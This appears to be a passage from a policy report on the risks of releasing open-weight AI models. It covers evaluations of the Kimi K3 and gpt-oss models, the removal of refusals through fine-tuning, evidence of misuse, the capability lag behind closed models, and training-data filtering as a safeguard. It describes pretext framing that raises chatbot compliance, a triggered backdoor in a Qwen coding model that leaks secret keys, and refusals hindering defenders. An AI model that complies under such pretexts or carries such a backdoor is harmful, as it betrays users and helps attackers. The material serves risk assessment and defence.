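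Within a year, gpt-oss-120b was itself part of the baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter coding model, CWM, with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. CWM solved 10 of 40 public security challenges, against 7 to 11 for the others, and none of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. The results in chemistry and biology were similar. Meta concluded that CWM added no severe risk beyond that of models already available, and released it.

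That is a reasonable conclusion for a small model with these scores. But Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. By May 2026, the date of the report, removing a model's refusals no longer required expertise. A free tool had automated the process six months earlier, and people who didn't want to run it could download thousands of models that others had already modified.

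Refusals may also have lowered Meta's scores. In some challenges, a model described a general strategy instead of carrying it out, which Meta thinks may be an effect of safety training. Meta saw several such answers from gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hard challenges. A score like that partly measures willingness to do the task, so it could rise after someone removes the refusals, even if the model has learned nothing new.

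General ability has risen quickly too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools in August 2025. By July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight model Inkling had scored 29.7% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored 40.1% on the text questions. The exam doesn't measure dangerous capability, but the scores show that a model in 2026 can be much stronger than gpt-oss-120b and still be "in line with other open-weight models".

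In 2025, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open-weight models to High without any single large step. A developer could show the combined effect of many small steps by reporting its results against both a fixed threshold and the open-weight models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

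### Testing Kimi K3 from outside

Two government bodies that test advanced models, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026. At the time, people could use the model only through Moonshot's hosted service. The two bodies published their results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the date by which it had promised to release the weights.

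They first used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it completes. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

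The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active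 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run network.

The testers switched off the safeguards that normally surround the American models. They left K3's safeguards on, but these never stopped it from attempting an attack, so refusals probably didn't lower its scores much. This makes the comparison fairer than it might appear. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

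Testing a hosted model has a great advantage, because the results can be available before the weights are released. However, the testers can't modify the model as its future users will. K3's testers learned how well the version Moonshot trained can attack computer systems, but not how much further training would improve that ability.

How much fine-tuning could raise K3's low scores could depend a lot on why they are low. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of this kind of distillation. If that explanation is right, K3 has strong general skills but lacks specialist training, some of which a fine-tuner could supply. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b achieved little in cybersecurity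 because that model lacked the general skills. It would be risky to assume that K3 would respond the same way.

K3 also raised the baseline. It beat GLM-5.2 by about eight points on ExploitBench and six steps in the simulated network, so the developer of a model that matches K3 can now report that the model adds nothing new.

### Why the results are lower bounds

A test of this kind can show that a model is able to do something, but not that nobody will ever get the model to do more, because testers have limited time and try only some of the possible methods. OpenAI says in its model card that its cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds for this reason.

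Better tools are the most obvious way to exceed a developer's test results. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a browser and a command line, and Meta gave CWM only basic programming tools. Other researchers had already found that models do better at hacking when software helps them keep track of their progress and divide the work among several copies. People will keep improving this software, and they can connect it to weights they downloaded years earlier.

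New data could also help. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The cybersecurity set, for example, had many code-breaking puzzles but no real flaws still unknown to the software's makers. They also did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, although they thought doing so might improve the model further. Someone could also merge a version whose refusals had been removed with one that another person had fine-tuned for chemistry or programming.

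The gap between a model's measured limit and its true one probably depends on the skill. OpenAI tried several methods to improve the model's cybersecurity performance and gained very little from any of them. In biology, taking the model's most common answer over repeated attempts did not help either. Those results suggest that in August 2025 the model was close to the best it could do with the tools of the time. A skill that the developer had never trained would leave more room for improvement.

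High test scores don't necessarily mean that a model would enable harm, however. Answering written questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and a simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than most real ones. A developer may therefore underestimate how well a modified model would score on a test and still overestimate what a criminal could do with it.

### Who publishes such tests?

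Specialists in terrorist misuse have proposed that developers of leading open-weight models try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, the developer would restrict or cancel the release. The specialists believe a competent team could do this testing in a few weeks.

There is little doubt that people can remove a model's refusals, so a developer would tell the public more by reporting how much the removal cost, how much ability the model kept, and what the model could do after further training in a dangerous field.

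When OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it published the scores and an outline of its methods but kept the modified weights private. Even an outline could help attackers, but Wallace and colleagues judged that this risk did not outweigh the benefits of openness, because they shared only general descriptions.

Among the 2026 releases, Inkling's testing comes closest to covering the changes strangers might make. Thinking Machines Lab released the 975-billion-parameter model in July, after testing versions with refusals suppressed. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published two weeks later, describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, along with tests by four outside organizations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It gave no scores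 for the modified versions, so outsiders can't check how close the decision was.

The company did do more than compare scores. It called a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the weights of the company's next model would stay private until outside safety testing was complete.

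Meta's report on CWM contains no such test, though the company says it plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future reports. Moonshot is not known to have published one for K3. Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* covers the model's speed, price and coding scores and mentions no test with the safeguards removed, but a news story about a launch could easily omit one.

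If every developer had to publish a test, those that had little money, used poor training software or didn't try very hard would get less out of their models than OpenAI could. Their results would look misleadingly reassuring. Readers can judge such a report only if it states the budget, the kinds of methods the team tried and who reviewed the work.

Companies that use open-weight models have to do some testing themselves, because the developer tested only its own version. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting how well it does its job, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which proves that a file is identical to the one its publisher signed. The original developer's signature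 can't verify a compressed copy from a redistributor, because compression changes the file.

Testing the copy may not reveal deliberate tampering either. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When a particular trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. A tester who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to find the backdoor.

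Malicious fine-tuning tests have so far supported the decision to release. That may change, since Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Thinking Machines Lab said in July that it had not yet worked out which results should stop a release.

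## How much harm do modified models add?

OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab each published weights after concluding that the model would add little to the danger from models people already had. This is a judgement about marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond that from existing models and other technologies. The same question applies to a model whose refusals someone has removed. It adds harm only if it is capable enough to help with something harmful, reaches a person who wants to do it, and helps that person more than the alternatives would:

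added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here N is the number of people who try, p₁ is their chance of success with the modified model, p₀ is their chance with the next-best tool, and D is the damage from each success. Suppose 1,000 people use a modified model to attempt a fraud and 12% succeed. If 10% would have succeeded with a search engine and an ordinary chatbot, the model accounts for 20 of the 120 frauds. This assumes that the same people would have tried without the model. If the model's encouragement persuades someone to try, it contributes to all the harm that person does.

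The next-best tool also depends on whether the question is about releasing a model or modifying it. If a volunteer removes a model's refusals, the next-best tool is the original model, which may already comply with harmful requests. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For such a model, nearly all the added risk in those fields comes from releasing it rather than from removing its refusals.

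### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best closed models are a rough upper limit on what any open-weight model can do. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for general benchmark scores. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks both general ability and hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions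 from tests with private ones.

| Source | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
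| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Semafor compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, where cheating is fairly easy. A single test can also be very misleading. In Z.ai's own testing, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws. That score beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability puts the same model more than half a year behind.

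AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The gap in hacking seems to have narrowed, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

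Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is risky, and Mozilla is a strong advocate of open models. Developers who learn partly by distilling the leading models may also find it harder to overtake those models than to follow them.

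These figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on home graphics cards trail the leading models by a year or less. Someone who modifies a model on a desktop computer therefore has a less capable model than someone who rents servers or pays a company such as Abliteration.ai for access.

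### What defenders can do with the time

The capabilities of open-weight models lag behind those of the newest closed models, which limits the risk that modified models add. AISI calls this lag "preparation time". If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw in April and open-weight models trail by six months, companies with access to the closed model have until October to find and fix such flaws. After that, attackers can look for them with a model that nobody monitors.

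In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If open-weight models lagged by the four to seven months AISI estimates, they would have reached that level between August and November. But AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict when, or whether, they will make the same jump.

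Low prices make an older model more useful to an attacker. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the network. Repeated attempts would help with steps it completes only occasionally, but not with steps it can't do at all.

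Six months' warning doesn't help much against some kinds of attack. When Firefox's programmers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Abliteration.ai had been selling a modified version of the same model since September. For attacks like these, the defenders' deadline is the release of the next update, and the remedy is to send out fixes sooner.

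Physical defenses take longer to build than software updates. Bengio and colleagues list several that could limit a biological attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. They found little concrete evidence of how well most of these would work against AI-assisted threats.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with them that it is too late to confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. This is a good reason to prepare, but the lag is still useful, because an organization that needs four months to replace a vulnerable system is much better off with six months' notice than with none.

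### Who misuses modified models?

Accounts of misuse often combine three different kinds of evidence: harm to real people, published software, and answers a model gave to researchers. Evidence of harm matters most, but it is much scarcer than the other two.

Sexual abuse material involving children is the clearest case of added harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, has reported that offenders fine-tune open-weight image models to produce it, including new images of real victims. Making the image is itself a crime, and the offender needs no laboratory, accomplice or technical skill beyond running the model. Most hosted image services try to block such requests, so a modified model can let an offender make images that those services wouldn't.

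Text models cause related problems. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions starting at $19.99 a month. It runs on two models that do not refuse requests, which it lists under new names. Some of its characters involved child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such characters and has begun to remove them, but some users have evaded the rules.

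Most of the demand that Lin and colleagues found was for sexual content. They identified 52 web services that ran on models without refusals, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Of the 11,598 models on their list, 3,446 were advertised for erotic role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. The researchers class all the erotic services as malicious, which overstates the amount of crime because much sexual fiction about adults is legal. They also found 32 listings connected with such models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

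Evidence from actual attacks is harder to interpret. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions by itself, so "open-source" may describe the program rather than the model inside it. The finding also doesn't show that anyone had removed a model's refusals.

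Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, according to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). These totals don't separate modified models from ordinary chatbots. They also don't show whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI, and marginal risk depends on that.

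There is far more evidence of published software. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend models with their refusals removed. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. GPT-5 classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. As with the count of models, nobody checked GPT-5's labels.

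A published application may have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest only roughly, but seven is very few. An earlier search by Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used models without refusals. They put only 14 in their malicious categories, and none of those was for hacking. 10a Labs counted 257 security tools and nine dedicated malware generators. Its later search date and different definitions probably explain much of the difference.

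New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before the automated tool for removing refusals appeared. 10a Labs connects the increase with the growth of a program that installs and runs models with a single command, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. Another 110 refer to the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a modified model without installing anything. How many people a modified model reaches seems to depend more on convenience than on how many such models exist.

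Companies can detect misuse of closed models much more easily than misuse of open-weight models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no company could have noticed. The lack of similar cases involving modified models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare. It is stronger evidence that large attacks are rare, because the police would investigate those whatever tools the attackers had used.

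### Compared with a search engine

If people can find the same instructions on the web, a model that provides them adds little harm. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much more models help than web searches in a pilot study published in July 2026. It sent requests based on terrorist activity to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. For comparison, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time. A response gave "usable uplift" if it helped more than those results.

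About a third of the responses met that standard. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found. Nine of them gave technically accurate instructions that were detailed enough to act on.

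The two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they can't account for most of the uplift. If every model received the same number of requests, each gave about 92 responses, so the two modified models together gave about 175 compliant ones. Even if all 175 counted as uplift, the other 25 models would still have given uplift in about 28% of their responses.

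A dishonest user can also get more out of an ordinary model. When the researchers described the purpose of a request as research instead of harm, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. If three models decided independently, a person who tried that pretext with all of them would get at least one answer 80% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.42)³ = 0.80

The true figure is probably lower, because different models tend to refuse the same requests. Modified models still have practical advantages for such a person because they usually answer the first time and can run where no company keeps a record.

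How much harm a modified model adds depends on the subject. The unmodified models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so removing refusals could make a large difference there. They refused only about a third of requests about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms, so a person often wouldn't need a modified model for those subjects.

Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative minimum. It asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has identified. But an automated search may miss sources that a patient person would find in specialist forums or books, which would make the models look more helpful than they are. The figures of 89% and 100% also come from only two modified models, and they measure willingness to answer, not the quality of the advice.

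Other tests confirm that mainstream chatbots help with dangerous requests. In a study, reported by Gizmodo, of whether chatbots would help plan public violence, Anthropic's Claude did best, yet it declined to give practical help in only 49 of 72 cases. Biosecurity experts have obtained detailed answers from several widely available chatbots about modifying and deploying pathogens, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm.

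These failures weaken the case that modified models add much harm today, but the developer of a closed model can respond to them. The company whose chatbot alarmed Relman later added safeguards, although he thought they were insufficient. If closed models become harder to misuse while modified ones do not, the difference between them will grow, even if the modified models become no more capable.

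### From an answer to an attack

Sceptics argue that a lack of information is rarely what stops an attacker. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, makes this point in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), even though her team found the open-weight models it tested comparable to the leading models and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. An attacker with good instructions still has to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

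An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of getting good instructions and a 10% chance of completing each of the four later steps. The chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

If a modified model raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the total rises to 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. But if the model also gives enough practical help to double the chance of success at each later step, the total becomes

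0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00144, or about 1 in 700

The model less than doubles the danger in the first case and multiplies it by 29 in the second. Much of the disagreement about biological risk is over which case is closer to the truth. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which suggested it would give limited help with the later steps. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. Guerra says it is really hard to test the risk of the whole process, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of parts of it.

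Skill and materials are a smaller obstacle in hacking than in biology, because the attack takes place on computers and a model can carry out many of the steps itself. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A week after K3's release, Semafor judged that Chinese open-weight models didn't appear capable of doing much damage yet. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox three months later make that judgment hard to defend for hacking, though it may still be right about biology.

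Other sceptics doubt that terrorists will use the technology well. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize the assumption that violent extremists adopt new tools quickly and skilfully. This is a useful correction to accounts that assume every new capability will lead to a new kind of attack. But a modified model is easier to adopt than most new technologies. A small one is free, runs on an ordinary computer and responds to plain language, so even a group that has been slow to adopt drones or encryption might find a use for it.

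### What defenders and researchers gain

Refusals can hinder people trying to prevent harm. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a security breach after closed models refused to help, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Investigators have to read malicious code and reconstruct what an attacker did, so their questions can look much like the attacker's.

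AISI warns about the dangers of open weights but also relies on them for some of its safety research. Outside researchers could not have traced, layer by layer, how harmless fine-tuning weakens Llama's refusals if Meta had offered the model only through a hosted service. AISI's other arguments for open weights are that users can adapt the models to particular tasks and that no provider can change or withdraw a model they depend on.

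These benefits come mostly from open weights in general. Removing refusals also helps a smaller group whose work a standard model would block, such as malware analysts and courts that need accurate summaries of violent evidence. Some of these users could instead get special access to a closed model, which would usually be more capable and would leave a record of their use. But they would need a company's approval, which a small hospital or a security team in a poorer country may not get.

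Attackers and defenders can use the same AI abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that AI can detect phishing, classify malware and find software flaws before criminals do, and that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for such flaws, reportedly stopped an attack in 2025. Finding a flaw helps the software's owner only if the owner can fix it before someone else uses it. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall is uncertain. In biosecurity, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite concludes that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

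## Can a model be built to resist harmful fine-tuning?

A model without refusals can only provide what it knows or can work out, so a developer who plans to publish weights can keep dangerous material out of the training data. Alternatively, the developer can leave that material in and train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Filtering the data has worked better so far, at least for specialized biology, although an attacker who already had suitable data could undo its effect with less than $100 of computing. Safeguards added after pretraining have mostly failed when other researchers tried longer or different attacks.

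### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on larger language models than earlier public studies had used. They wanted a model that understood ordinary biology but lacked the specialized knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check, so they built a filter with two stages:

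1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which a Llama model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer discards those that score above a chosen threshold.

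The word search takes little computing but is crude, since a harmless article may mention pathogens several times. The second stage is more accurate but takes more computing per document, so running it on only 8% of them saves computing. It used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per processor per hour.

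The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of pretraining they discarded every document the word search caught, 8.4% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the sensitive biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The usual multiple-choice format is less reliable, because always picking the longest answer on the standard test scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

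Next, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once, after a batch of examples), more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This resistance is an advantage because even harmless fine-tuning easily weakens refusals.

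Filtering the training data holds up longer against harmful fine-tuning than training a model to refuse, because the attacker has to teach the filtered model the subject instead of only removing refusals from a model that already knows it.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and supplied each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well. An attacker could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search tool.

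How much this matters depends on how easy the information is to find. If a novice can find and understand the right paper, the model adds little by reading it for them. But experts search the web better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained on material from a field may likewise find and combine sources that a model without that training would miss. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the supplied abstracts, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

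Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of those documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to agree to a bad request. A filtered model therefore still needs refusal training for everything the filter doesn't cover. Adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, which the team also tried, didn't improve on filtering. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough vocabulary to guess better.

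The main evidence against filtering is that gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as o4-mini. But the difference Wallace and colleagues cite between the models is that OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison reveals little about OpenAI's filter for hazardous material. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing nearly every relevant document. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and complain that companies seldom publish how much data they remove. More hopefully, Wallace and colleagues infer from the result that attackers may not gain much by putting the missing biology data back.

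It is also unclear whether filtering would work in models much larger than 6.9 billion parameters, which might learn more from the few documents a filter misses. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better as models grow, but it comes from smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the filter suppressed the unwanted subject more strongly in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

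Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations, and developers often publish the weights. The researchers trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models' predictions about viral proteins only 36% as much as the unfiltered models'. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. Most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses, so the filter worked less broadly than the averages suggest.

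The protection was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance and cost between $47 and $79. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this fine-tuning took between 0.2% and 0.4% as much computing as pretraining.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot tried to withhold a dangerous skill from a model more than 400 times the size of O'Brien's. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is a version of K3 with far more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As the company scaled up this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks among the reinforcement learning problems and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training.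 Moonshot removed both from the training of the open-weight version and kept the general coding tasks.

The company measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model is given the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run arbitrary code on the target. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 had solved 33.3%.

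Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it shows that removing the data had a small but measurable effect. The new training still raised the score by 47.7 points, compared with the 57.2 it would have added if the data had been kept. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest presumably came from training that also makes the model better at programming.

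An attacker could make up the difference with a little persistence. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would succeed on 42.5% of single attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.425)³ = 0.81

1 − (1 − 0.425)⁵ = 0.94

With five attempts, the released model would do better than the unrestricted version did with three. The true benefit of extra attempts is smaller, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never succeed at some of them. But an attacker who runs the model privately can make many more than five attempts.

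Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points. OpenAI gained little when it trained gpt-oss-120b on security challenges, but it hadn't withheld such skills from that model. K3.1 Pro might recover more easily because it has the general skills and lacks only some of the specialist practice, though its size would make the attempt expensive. Whether it can recover matters less than it would with a more effective filter, since even a complete recovery would only take the model from 81.0% to about 90%.

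K3.1 Pro is also not a test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started from a model that had finished pretraining and could already solve a third of the tasks. The cuts could only limit what the model learned afterwards.

### Skills with two uses

Hacking is harder to filter out than specialized biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a model that helps students with cell biology. But breaking into a program requires understanding how it manages memory, checks its input and communicates with other programs, which any good programmer also needs to understand. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the skills for which the value of filtering is still an open question.

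Moonshot could have made deeper cuts, but they would probably have weakened coding, the skill it most wanted to advertise. It reported a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used coding as their example of this conflict between safety and commercial goals.

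The conflict affects defensive security as well as commerce. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model too weak to help an attacker would also be less useful to a hospital's security team. Filtering in biology similarly makes models less useful to researchers who study the excluded subjects, but far fewer people study those subjects than write software.

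Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The standard is based on marginal risk relative to closed models, so the hacking ability it permits will rise as those models improve.

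### Training against simulated attacks

A developer who doesn't want to give up knowledge can try to make the safeguards themselves harder to remove. The usual approach is to attack the model over and over during training and adjust it so that the attacks achieve less. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

E[H(a(θ))] + λL(θ)

Here a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the model after that attack, and H measures how harmful it has become. E is the average over a range of attacks. L measures how much the safeguard reduces the model's usefulness, and λ sets how heavily that reduction counts.

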